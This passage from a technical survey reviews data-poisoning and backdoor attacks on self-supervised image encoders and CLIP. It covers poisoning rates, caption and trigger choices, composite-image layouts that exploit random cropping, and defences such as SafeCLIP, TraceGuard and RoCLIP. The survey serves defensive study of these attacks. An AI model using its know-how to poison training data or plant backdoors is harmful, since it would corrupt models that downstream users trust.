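Their new hypothesis has two parts. First, the square is rigid. Two crops of a dog can look very different, but the square looks nearly the same in both, so detecting it is an easy way to match the views. Second, the square appears only with the target class, so the encoder learns it as part of that class's context. At test time, the encoder responds so strongly to the square that this response overrides the rest of the picture.

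An invented calculation illustrates the first part. Let the unit vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ describe the ordinary content of two views, with similarity $c_1^\top c_2=0.5$. Suppose the encoder responds to the square by adding a unit vector $t$ that is perpendicular to all ordinary content. If both views contain the square, their features are $z_i=(c_i+t)/\sqrt{2}$ for $i=1,2$, and

$$\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)=\frac{c_1^\top c_2+1}{2}=0.75$$

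If only the first view contains the square, then $z_2=c_2$ and the similarity is $0.5/\sqrt{2}\approx0.35$. With a temperature of 0.2 and three negatives without the square, each with content similarity 0.1 to the first view, an encoder that ignores the square has a loss of about 0.34 for this image. If the encoder detects the square, the loss falls to about 0.10 when both views contain it and rises to about 0.55 when only one does. Training therefore favours detecting the square in the first case and discourages it in the second, which fits the control experiment.

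The calculation also shows that detecting the square is not enough for a backdoor. Here the square has its own direction, $t$, and nothing in the clean images would teach a classifier to associate that direction with Rottweilers. The attack needs the features of the square to overlap with those of the dog, and there is some evidence that they do. In a two-dimensional plot of features from a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder, 50 triggered images from ten classes lay close to the clean images of the target class. With a clean encoder, they were spread almost evenly.

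The control experiment doesn't show how this overlap arises. Pairs with the square in only one view can't create the backdoor alone, but they might help once the encoder has learned from other pairs to detect the square. The run with the extra random images comes closest to testing this, but in that run the square also appeared with every other class, which would weaken its link to the target. A more direct test would ensure that the square appears in both views of every poisoned photograph, but the paper doesn't report one. Saha and colleagues say only that their attack "probably" doesn't rely on the square being in one view.

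### Fewer poisoned images

With MoCo v2, the attack weakened as the poisoning rate fell. At 1%, with the square on every image of the target class, there were 1,683 false positives on average, a success rate of 34%. The success rate dropped to 9% at 0.5%, fell further at 0.2% and 0.1%, and was almost zero at 0.05%. The team later used the encoders poisoned at 1% to test a defence that distils a new encoder from the poisoned one with clean images.

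Changing the number of poisoned images also changed the share of clean images in the target class, which was zero at 1% poisoning and 95% at 0.05%. At both rates the square appeared only with the target class, as the hypothesis requires, so that condition alone doesn't guarantee a working backdoor.

### ImageNet with 1,000 classes

On the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues put the square on all the Rottweiler images, which make up 0.1% of the dataset, and pre-trained an encoder with MoCo v2. The number of triggered images classified as Rottweilers rose from 52 with a clean encoder to 1,013 with the poisoned one, or about 2% of the 50,000 validation images.

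This result is relevant to whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed number of images or a fixed share of the dataset. In the first version of the paper, putting the same trigger on all the Rottweiler images in ImageNet-100 gave a success rate of 43%, also with MoCo v2 and 1% of the labels. Both experiments used about 1,300 poisoned images, so the number of poisoned images alone can't determine the success rate.

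Part of the gap exists because the success rate counts only images classified as "Rottweiler". The other classes that received the most triggered images were "Doberman", "Staffordshire bullterrier", "schipperke" and "EntleBucher", all of them dogs. The square apparently moved images towards dogs in general, and ImageNet has many breeds. But accuracy on triggered images was only 5.6 points lower with the poisoned encoder than with the clean one, a difference of about 2,800 images. Even if all of those had been classified as dogs and counted as successes, the rate would still be far below 43%. This is limited evidence that the share of the dataset matters too, since it comes from one run with one class.

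An attacker can also target a broad category from the start. Saha and colleagues put the square on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to jaguars. That again came to 0.1% of ImageNet. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by "Egyptian cat" with 1,538. With this approach, the size of a single class no longer limits how many images the attacker can poison, but the attacker has less control over which label the classifier gives.

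### Target classes that are new to the dataset

The target class doesn't have to be in the original pre-training set. Tejankar and colleagues took the 700 training images of one dish from Food101, a dataset of food photographs in 101 categories, pasted the square onto all of them and added them to ImageNet-100. They pre-trained with BYOL and tested a Food101 classifier. On average over four target dishes, the classifier wrongly assigned 3,127 of 5,000 triggered images (63%) to the target dish, compared with 28 when the encoder was clean.

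This rate is much higher than the BYOL average for classes already in ImageNet-100, although the number of poisoned images was similar. One likely reason is that the encoder saw no clean photographs of the dish during pre-training. The classifier's labelled set contained the same 700 photographs, presumably without the square, whereas the original experiments kept the two sets apart. That overlap may also have helped the attack.

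### A trigger without a target

The untargeted attack caused a small average drop in accuracy, and most of it came from a single trigger, which lowered accuracy on triggered images from 46.5% to 30.6%. The other four triggers lowered it by about two points on average, and one of them had no effect. Since the poisoned images came from random classes in every run, the target class can't explain the differences between triggers. This makes it more likely that the choice of trigger also contributed to the spread in the main experiment.

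### Pre-training that does not match views

If the attack works because the encoder learns to match two views of an image, encoders trained in other ways should resist it. Saha and colleagues tested this with two older methods. Jigsaw cuts an image into pieces, shuffles them and trains a network to recognise the arrangement. RotNet rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a network to predict the angle.

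The attack almost completely failed on Jigsaw and RotNet. Poisoned encoders averaged 58 false positives with Jigsaw and 63 with RotNet, compared with 47 and 49 for clean encoders. Neither method is a practical alternative, though, because both were only about 20% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 50% for MoCo v2.

Weak features might also explain why the attack failed, though the first version of the paper provides some evidence against this. In that version, training classifiers on all the labels raised accuracy to about 45% for Jigsaw and 48% for RotNet. But no target class received more than 103 false positives, even though the square was on every image of that class.

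Poisoning still lowered RotNet's accuracy on images with the square. In the main experiment, accuracy on these images was 17.4% with the clean encoder and 13.7% with the poisoned one. With 10% of the labels, the figures were 34.6% and 26.6%, a wider gap. The poisoned encoder had apparently learned something about the square that disturbed its features without moving the images towards the target class.

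### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder (MAE), a more recent alternative, divides an image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, hides 75% of them and learns to reconstruct the hidden tiles. Its encoder is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of tiles. Saha and colleagues found that poisoning raised MAE's average number of false positives from 13 to only 82, or 1.7%.

This comparison changed several things at once. A linear classifier on MAE features performed poorly with 1% of the labels, so the team fine-tuned the whole encoder, adjusting its weights on the clean labelled images. Fine-tuning could have removed part of the backdoor. The network was also a different type from the ResNet-18 in the other experiments. The team mentioned fine-tuning as a possible explanation but left the question open.

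Tejankar and colleagues separated some of these factors by applying the attack to MoCo-v3, a form of two-view training, with the same type of vision transformer that MAE uses. With a frozen encoder and a linear classifier, the attack succeeded 34.5% of the time at 0.5% poisoning and 51.2% at 1%, so using a vision transformer does not by itself prevent the attack. At 0.5% poisoning, fine-tuning the encoder reduced false positives from 1,709 (34.5%) to 686 (13.9%).

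Fine-tuning thus removed more than half of the effect, but 13.9% is still well above the 2% for MAE. In the same study, poisoned and fine-tuned MAE encoders averaged 98 false positives over four classes. The comparison isn't exact, because the MoCo-v3 average covers ten classes and the team fine-tuned MAE for longer. Still, MAE seems to resist a single square for reasons beyond the network type and the fine-tuning.

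In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) removed the fine-tuning and tested frozen encoders with linear classifiers. They pre-trained on 20 ImageNet classes and poisoned up to 4.5% of the dataset, or about nine tenths of the target class, airliners. They also tested CAE, a related method that hides half of the image and predicts codes for the hidden tiles instead of their pixels. The table shows the share of triggered images assigned to the target class on two ten-class datasets, with the result for a clean encoder in brackets.

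| Encoder | Squares per image | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 53.0% (50.2%) | 28.9% (15.1%) |
| MAE | 9 | 98.9% (57.0%) | 97.7% (17.5%) |
| CAE | 1 | 26.6% (28.3%) | 12.5% (11.7%) |
| CAE | 9 | 52.0% (34.5%) | 15.7% (12.5%) |

On CIFAR-10, the square alone made a classifier built on a clean MAE encoder choose the target class about half the time, so the 53.0% for a single square after poisoning is hardly evidence of a backdoor. Nine squares worked very well on MAE, and three were enough for 96% on CIFAR-10. But nine squares can cover up to 45% of the picture, which anyone looking at the images would notice.

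Shen and colleagues suggest that a single square fails because MAE often hides it during pre-training. MAE would rarely hide the whole square, since a square of 50 by 50 pixels normally touches 16 tiles and the chance that all of them are hidden is about $0.75^{16}\approx1\%$. More often the encoder sees a few fragments, which may be too little to learn from. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for CAE, which hides fewer tiles than MAE and so should be easier to attack, but was harder. However, CAE's pre-training was half as long, which may have affected the result.

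The trigger pattern mattered as much as the number of squares. With nine copies of a plain white square, the attack on MAE had a success rate of 7% on STL-10, lower than with a clean encoder. One of the coloured triggers reached 63% on STL-10 but 0% on CIFAR-10. Placing a single square on the airliner instead of at a random position made almost no difference.

Repeating the square helps much less against two-view training. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted five copies instead of one onto each poisoned image, the success rate for MoCo-v3 rose only from 34.5% to 40.3%.

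## Poisoned captions: backdoors in image-text models such as CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from images paired with captions, so an attacker can name the target class in a poisoned image's caption. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted backdoors in such models by poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs, a fiftieth of the rate in the main SSL-Backdoor experiment.

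### How CLIP matches images with captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors of the same length. The original model learned from about 400 million image-text pairs collected from the web, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). For each batch of $N$ pairs, the training program compares every image with every caption. If $v_j$ is the vector of image $j$ and $w_j$ is the vector of its caption, the loss is

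$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_j,w_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_j,w_k)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_j,w_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_k,w_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks out the right caption for image $j$ among the $N$ captions in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks out the right image for caption $j$. Cosine similarity and the temperature $\tau$ work as in SimCLR's loss, except that CLIP adjusts $\tau$ during training.

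A customer can train a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, as with any other encoder, or use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled images. For this, the customer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. The classifier then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

This is why a caption gives the attacker something close to a label. Suppose that adding a patch to a photograph of a car changes its vector from $v$ to $v+p$, and let $w_{\text{car}}$ and $w_{\text{banana}}$ be the two class vectors, both of length 1. The classifier switches from "car" to "banana" if

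$$p^\top(w_{\text{banana}}-w_{\text{car}})>v^\top(w_{\text{car}}-w_{\text{banana}})$$

The right side is the lead "car" had without the patch. If the attacker supplies patched images with captions about bananas, training moves the vectors of patched images towards those of banana captions, which increases the left side. The two-view losses have no vector for a class, so they can't move patched images towards one directly.

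Unlike a label, a caption has a vector that training can change. The model could fit a poisoned pair by moving the caption's vector towards the image's, without corrupting the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions that name the target class, so that changing the features of one picture or patch is easier for the model than changing the vectors of all those captions.

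### Making one chosen image misclassified

The first attack, targeted poisoning, needs no trigger. The attacker picks one picture $x'$ and a wrong class for it, and adds the pairs

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x',c): c\in C\}$$

to the training data, where $C$ is a set of captions that name the wrong class. To make a picture of a dog count as a basketball, for example, the attacker pairs it with several captions about basketball. Carlini and Terzis found such captions by searching the training set for the class name. Some of them were misleading, since a caption can mention a basketball hoop without a ball, but most were good enough. They also tried the 80 standard phrases that CLIP uses to describe classes, such as "a photo of a basketball".

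Carlini and Terzis trained 32 CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs. For each attack, they picked a random validation image and one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random as the attacker's target, and they used between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. With three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the dataset, the zero-shot classifier assigned the image to the attacker's class 40% of the time. A linear classifier trained on 50,000 ImageNet images was vulnerable in the same cases.

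On a subset of YFCC with 15 million captioned images, an attack with 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. This was half the success rate on Conceptual Captions, although the share of poisoned pairs was the same and their number was five times as high, so neither the share nor the number alone predicts the success rate. The study of web-scale poisoning tested this kind of attack on LAION-400M.

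Three pairs are enough partly because the picture to be misclassified is in the training data, so the model only has to memorise it. A backdoor, by contrast, has to work on pictures that were not in the training data.

### Making any image with a patch misclassified

For the backdoor, the attacker puts the same patch on many different images and gives each a caption that names the target class:

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x_i\oplus b,\,c): c\in C,\ x_i\in X\}$$

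Here $X$ is a set of ordinary training images, and $x_i\oplus b$ is image $x_i$ with the patch $b$ on it. The images don't have to show the target class. The patch was a 16 by 16 pixel checkerboard in the upper left corner. It covered about 0.5% of the picture, a tenth of the area of the squares in SSL-Backdoor. All the captions came from the dataset, and this time Carlini and Terzis left out CLIP's standard phrases to assume less about what the attacker knows.

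Many targeted attacks can be tested on one model, but only one backdoor can, so each poisoning rate required training 32 new models. The experiment took about 10,000 GPU-hours. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, the backdoor attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. Neither type of attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images by a statistically significant amount.

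In some cases, the backdoor worked on the zero-shot classifier but not on a linear classifier trained on the features. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why. This may be because the poisoned captions pull patched images towards text vectors, which the zero-shot classifier uses directly, while a linear classifier learns its own weights from clean images. The SSL-Backdoor results all come from trained classifiers, so the 50% figure is not directly comparable with them.

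Huang and colleagues, who found the birthday cakes in CC3M, repeated the experiment with "banana" as the target. They reached a zero-shot success rate of 100% at the same poisoning rate, or about 230 pairs in their smaller copy of the dataset. Their poisoned captions followed the standard phrases, which may explain why the attack was stronger. The success rate was 99.8% at 0.1% poisoning with a vision transformer as the image encoder.

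### Measuring a backdoor with fewer models

Training 32 models for every setting would have been too expensive for further tests, so Carlini and Terzis introduced a measure that varies less from model to model, the backdoor z-score:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

The term $s_{\text{patched}}$ is the average similarity between the features of two different images that both have the patch, and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the average for two images without it. The divisor $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation of the similarities between clean images. The paper's formula divides by the variance instead, but the reported scores fit the standard deviation. In one model poisoned at 0.01%, two clean images typically had a similarity of 0.1 and two patched images had 0.78, a difference of about five standard deviations.

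The more similar two images are, the more likely the classifier is to give them the same label, so a high score suggests a working backdoor. But the score doesn't involve the target class, so it would also be high if patched images formed a tight group that the classifier assigned to some other class. The score is therefore better suited to comparing settings of one attack than to estimating how often the attack succeeds.

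### Dataset size, model size and patch placement

The SSL-Backdoor experiments left open whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping 300 poisoned pairs and varying the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor remained about equally strong. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to 1 million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million.

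They conclude that enlarging the dataset doesn't stop the attack once the model has seen enough poisoned pairs. Their results also fit another explanation, that the attack works only while the poisoned share of the dataset stays above a low threshold. With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack began to fail at a share somewhere between 0.0075% and 0.00375%, while the share for 300 pairs never fell below 0.01%. If that threshold applied to LAION-400M's 400 million pairs, an attacker would need between 15,000 and 30,000 poisoned pairs. An attacker could have supplied that many images cheaply through lapsed domains, but would need entries whose published captions already name the target class.

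Larger models were easier to attack. Models with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. With 5 million parameters the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

The best placement for the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch fixed in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while random placement gave almost zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement produced the stronger backdoor, which worked wherever the patch appeared at test time. Carlini and Terzis had expected random placement to always be worse, because the model has to recognise the patch in more positions. In a separate test with 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 by 2 pixel patch failed, a 4 by 4 patch began to work, and patches larger than 16 by 16 were not clearly better.

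### Why so few poisoned pairs are enough

The contrast with image-only training is partly due to measuring poisoned images as a share of the training data. In absolute numbers, SSL-Backdoor used about twice as many as the CLIP attack (650 versus 300). But SSL-Backdoor had a success rate of only 2% with 1,300 poisoned images in the full ImageNet, so the captions evidently make a large difference.

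Captions help the attacker in two ways. The caption pulls the patched image straight towards the target class, whereas in two-view training the patch's features must come to overlap with those of the class less directly. The attacker can also put the patch on pictures that have nothing else in common, so the patch is the only visible feature that predicts the caption. In SSL-Backdoor, every poisoned picture shows the target class, so the encoder can match two views of a dog, for example, without using the patch.

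Huang and colleagues removed the second advantage by putting the patch only on images whose captions already contained "banana" and leaving the captions unchanged. With a ResNet-50, this attack succeeded 95.0% of the time when 0.07% of the pairs were poisoned. That is about 1,600 pairs, seven times as many as with rewritten captions. With a vision transformer, it succeeded only 19.0% of the time. Truthful captions can therefore produce a strong backdoor, but the attack needs more poisoned pairs and its success depends more on the network.

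These attacks work more like supervised poisoning than like an attack on learning without labels. Carlini and Terzis write that their method "directly follows how poisoning attacks work on supervised classification", and Huang and colleagues suggest that a keyword repeated in template captions acts much like a label. Success against CLIP is therefore poor evidence that an image-only encoder is vulnerable. The similarity matters less for practical security, because an attacker usually has to get a wrong label past human checkers to poison a supervised dataset, but nobody reads the captions in a web-scale collection.

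### Defences for image-text pairs

Defenders can also check the captions. SafeCLIP, the method in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), divides the image-caption pairs into a safe set and a risky set during pre-training and applies the CLIP loss only to the safe set. It trains the image and text encoders separately on the risky pairs, so that the model does not learn to associate an image with a suspicious caption, and gradually enlarges the safe set. This reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, and that of several backdoors from as much as 100% to 0%.

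The result depends on sorting the pairs correctly. Huang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP's detection step on its own, measuring how often a random poisoned pair gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. With a ResNet-50, this happened 83% of the time for the patch trigger but 46% for a photographic colour filter, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Their own method looks for outliers. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data and compare each image's features with those of a random batch. At low poisoning rates, a batch of 1,024 pairs rarely contains two poisoned ones, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are clean images some distance away. One of their scores is

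$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A score well above 1 means that $q$ lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. For the patch, a poisoned pair outscored a clean one 99.86% of the time. The team then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a refined version of this measure and trained a new model from scratch. Success rates fell below 1% for most triggers, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The weak point was the attack with unchanged captions on a vision transformer, where the detection figure was only 71%.

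*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters the data without first training a model on it. For each image, it uses public pretrained encoders to find the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions resemble that image's caption. A patched car image with a banana caption fails this check because the most similar images show cars and have captions about cars. TraceGuard also searches for repeated phrases and for phrases whose removal would make a caption fit better, then removes pairs that rank as suspicious on several of these measures. It caught every poisoned pair in the patch backdoor but also discarded 4.5% of the clean pairs.

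In the same comparison, a filter called Detect-CLIP, apparently the outlier method of Huang and colleagues, caught only 4.8% of the poisoned pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect detection they reported. The discrepancy may arise because the method relies on features from a model that has already learned the trigger, which an encoder trained on other data has not.

A backdoor attack can still succeed after a filter removes most of the poisoned data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes data-only attacks that use plausible but malicious captions to target either one chosen image or a trigger phrase. In TraceGuard's test of ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without the filter. Removing all the poisoned pairs in a separate control lowered the success rate to 1.55%. *Robust Contrastive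 Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that targeted poisoning also still succeeded 53.84% of the time after a filter had discarded at least three quarters of the poison.

TraceGuard also removed between 5% and 20% of the data in datasets that contained no poison. It missed the poisoned pairs of the BadCLIP++ attack at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and an attacker who relies on expired domains would poison far less than 5% of the data.

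RoCLIP, the defence proposed in the 2023 paper, changes which captions go with which images during pre-training. In that paper's experiments, it reduced the success rates of both targeted poisoning and backdoors to 0%. When Li, Xiao and colleagues tried RoCLIP against a different poisoning attack, it lowered the attack's success by 21 points but also lowered ordinary performance by 59. TraceGuard lowered the attack's success by 20 points and ordinary performance by half a point.

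### Poisoning a model that is already trained

Carlini and Terzis trained their models on poisoned pairs from the start, as did Huang and colleagues. An attacker can also target the smaller dataset that someone uses to fine-tune an already trained CLIP model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) created backdoored models for its tests by fine-tuning existing CLIP models on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. The same 1,500 pairs would be less than 0.0004% of the 400 million in CLIP's original training set. A poisoning rate measured in fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much of a web-scale collection an attacker would have to control.

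Some attacks on CLIP also assume much more than access to data. *BadCLIP++* (2026), for example, describes a training-control attack like BadEncoder.

A defence that works during fine-tuning may not work during pre-training. CleanCLIP repairs a backdoored model by fine-tuning it on clean image-text pairs. It combines the usual CLIP loss with losses that compare images with images and texts with texts, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target caption. The RoCLIP paper reports that the same combination of losses stopped neither targeted poisoning nor backdoors when used to pre-train a model on poisoned data. Someone training from scratch on web data also has no clean pairs with which to repair the model, unless someone has vetted a set separately.

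## PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder: composite images that exploit random cropping

An attacker who can't write captions can still link two unrelated things by putting them in the same picture. If a picture has a stop sign on the left and a speed-limit sign on the right, one random crop may show only the stop sign and the other only the speed-limit sign. Two-view training then moves the features of the two signs closer together. PoisonedEncoder uses such composites to make a classifier misclassify particular pictures, and CorruptEncoder uses them to connect a trigger with a class.

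### How often two crops separate two things

Suppose a picture consists of two squares side by side, each with sides of length 1, and the training program cuts out square crops with sides of length 1/2. The left edge of a crop can lie anywhere between 0 and 3/2. The crop falls wholly inside the left square if its left edge lies between 0 and 1/2, which has a probability of 1/3. It is equally likely to fall wholly inside the right square or to straddle the border. The vertical position makes no difference, because both squares fill the full height.

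The program draws the two crops independently, so they land in different squares with probability

$$2\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{9}\approx 22\%$$

where the factor 2 covers both orders. For crops with side $s\le 1$, the same reasoning gives $2\left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^2$. This is 45% for $s=0.1$ but less than 2% for $s=0.9$, so small crops do most of the separating.

Random cropping helps the attacker when one crop shows only the first square and the other shows only the second. The crops then have nothing in common, so the encoder can match them only by giving the contents of the two squares similar features. In SSL-Backdoor, both crops usually show the dog, so the encoder can match them without using the trigger. This may be why Saha and colleagues found almost no backdoor when they allowed the trigger into only one view.

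### PoisonedEncoder: misclassifying pictures chosen in advance

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attacker who picks one or more pictures in advance and a wrong class for each. For example, the attacker might want a traffic-sign classifier to label one particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit, or a face-mask classifier to label one unmasked person as masked. The main attack uses no trigger, so the attacker submits the chosen picture unaltered at test time. The classifier should handle all other pictures normally, even other photographs of the same sign. PoisonedEncoder is therefore not a backdoor in the usual sense, but the image-only counterpart of the targeted poisoning that Carlini and Terzis tried on CLIP.

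Liu and his co-workers express the attacker's aim as two nested optimisation problems:

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,r)\in Q}\mathrm{sim}\left(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,f_{\theta^*}(r)\right)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D\cup P;\theta)$$

The set $Q$ contains every pair of a chosen picture $x$ and a reference image $r$ of its wrong class, across all the downstream tasks the attacker targets, and $|Q|$ is the number of pairs. The second line is ordinary pre-training, which finds the encoder weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean images $D$ and the poisoned images $P$ together. In the first line, the attacker looks for the poisoned images that make the resulting encoder give each chosen picture features as similar as possible to those of its reference images.

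To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to work out how each change to a poisoned image alters the finished encoder. An attacker who knows neither the clean images nor the loss cannot do this. PoisonedEncoder instead builds images so that ordinary training on them works towards the attacker's goal. Each poisoned image combines a chosen picture with a reference image of the wrong class. For each one, the attacker randomly places the chosen picture to the left of the reference image, to its right, above it or below it.

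In the main experiments, the team pre-trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images. They used 50 reference images and poisoned 1% of the dataset, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The downstream tasks were STL-10, the two-class Facemask dataset and EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs of ten kinds of land. Each trial used one chosen picture and one randomly chosen wrong class, and the results are counts of successes out of ten trials.

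| Pre-training data | Downstream task | Witches' Brew | ICP | PoisonedEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Facemask | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | STL-10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Facemask | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | EuroSAT | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two baselines are older attacks that the team adapted to pre-training. Witches' Brew, designed for supervised learning, adjusts the poisoned images step by step and needs access to a clean encoder. ICP blends the chosen picture with reference images instead of placing them next to each other. PoisonedEncoder succeeded in 43 of 60 trials, compared with 27 for ICP and 3 for Witches' Brew, though ten trials per task are too few to rank the attacks on any single task. In most cases, accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than one point.

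The attack also worked on a larger dataset, succeeding in 7 of 10 trials with the full ImageNet as pre-training data and Facemask as the task. The poisoning rate was still 1%, or about 13,000 images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred would have been enough.

### Clean separation is rare in practice

The 2/9 calculation assumes smaller crops than the PoisonedEncoder experiments used. Those experiments shrank each composite to 32 by 32 pixels and used crops covering between 8% and 100% of its area. If the crops are square and all areas in that range are equally likely, a crop has about a 3% chance of lying wholly inside a given half, and the two crops land in different halves about 0.2% of the time. With 500 poisoned images and 300 epochs, that happens only about 250 times during all of pre-training.

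Yet the attack often succeeded. A few hundred such pairs may be enough, or crops that show mostly one half and a little of the other may also contribute. The second explanation seems more likely because such crops are far more common, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

The attack succeeded more often with all four layouts than with any single one. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with all four and in 4 to 6 with one. On Tiny-ImageNet, it succeeded in 7 trials with all four and in 2 to 4 with one. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of the poisoned images.

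The choice of wrong class mattered even more. In a separate test with CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the team tried nine pictures for each wrong class. The attack succeeded with all nine for most classes, but with only five for "monkey" and one for "dog". The downstream classifier recognised 54% of ordinary monkeys and 50% of ordinary dogs, compared with 72% of test images overall. Moving a picture's features towards those of a dog photograph achieves little if the classifier doesn't recognise that photograph as a dog.

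The same construction can plant a backdoor if the attacker joins a reference image to a picture of another class with a trigger on it, instead of to a chosen picture. Liu et al. tested this by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target class and a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels as the trigger. The STL-10 classifier assigned 96.5% of triggered test images to "airplane", averaged over ten runs. However, the patch covers about a tenth of a 32 by 32 picture, and they don't report results for the same patch with a clean encoder.

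### CorruptEncoder: optimising the layout

Liu, Jia and Gong then worked with Jinghuai Zhang on CorruptEncoder, an attack designed for triggers from the start, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2024. In the first version, *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the attacker cuts the object out of each reference image and pastes it, with the trigger, onto an unrelated background.

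The cut-out is meant to keep the encoder from linking the trigger to the reference image's background. An attacker with only three reference images must use each of them in hundreds of composites. If those composites include a whole photograph of a dog on grass, the encoder may link the trigger to the grass as much as to the dog. Cutting out the dog and varying the background leaves the dog as the only thing that regularly appears with the trigger.

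The attacker also has to decide how large the background should be and where to put the object and the trigger. Zhang and colleagues choose the layout that maximises the probability that one crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger. Let $o$ be the rectangle that contains the object, $e$ the square trigger, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ two square crops with side $s$. The two probabilities for a given crop size are

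$$p_1(s)=\Pr(V_1\subset o),\qquad p_2(s)=\Pr(V_2\supset e\ \text{ and }\ V_2\cap o=\emptyset)$$

and the overall probability is their product, averaged over all crop sizes up to the shorter side $S$ of the picture:

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

The first crop has to lie inside the object, because part of a dog is often enough to recognise it. The second has to contain the whole trigger, which is much smaller. The integral covers only the case where $V_1$ is the object crop and $V_2$ is the trigger crop. Including the reverse case, as the 2/9 calculation does, would double $p$ without changing which layout is best.

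Suppose an image is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The object fills the left half, and a 40-pixel square trigger sits in the centre of the right half. If crops are 60-pixel squares, a crop's left edge can vary over 140 pixels and its top edge over 40. The crop lies inside the object for 40 of the 140 pixels of horizontal positions, at any height, so $p_1=40/140\approx0.29$. It contains the whole trigger and none of the object for 20 of the 140 pixels horizontally and 20 of the 40 vertically, so $p_2=\frac{20}{140}\times\frac{20}{40}\approx0.07$. The product $p_1p_2$ is about 2%.

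The trigger should be in the centre of the free area. If it were at the right edge, a crop could contain it only by ending exactly at that edge, which has zero probability. The object should be in a corner, to leave the largest unbroken space for the trigger. In a side-by-side layout, the background should be exactly as high as the object, since any extra height only adds crops that miss both.

Zhang and colleagues prove these three results, but they could find the best background width only numerically, at about twice the width of the object. A narrower background leaves too little room for crops around the trigger, and a wider one adds empty space. The same holds for height when the object and the trigger lie one above the other. In experiments, the attack success rate also peaked at a background-to-object ratio of two, and placing the trigger in the centre worked better than placing it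 at random.

Another experiment, which varied the augmentations, also supports the cropping argument. The attack's success rate was 90% with the full set of augmentations, 69% with random cropping alone, and 2% with everything except cropping, the same as for a clean encoder. Some of the drop to 2% may reflect a worse encoder, because accuracy on ordinary images also fell by half. But the attack also failed under localized cropping, a defence that takes both crops from neighbouring regions and reduces accuracy much less.

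### Results with three reference images

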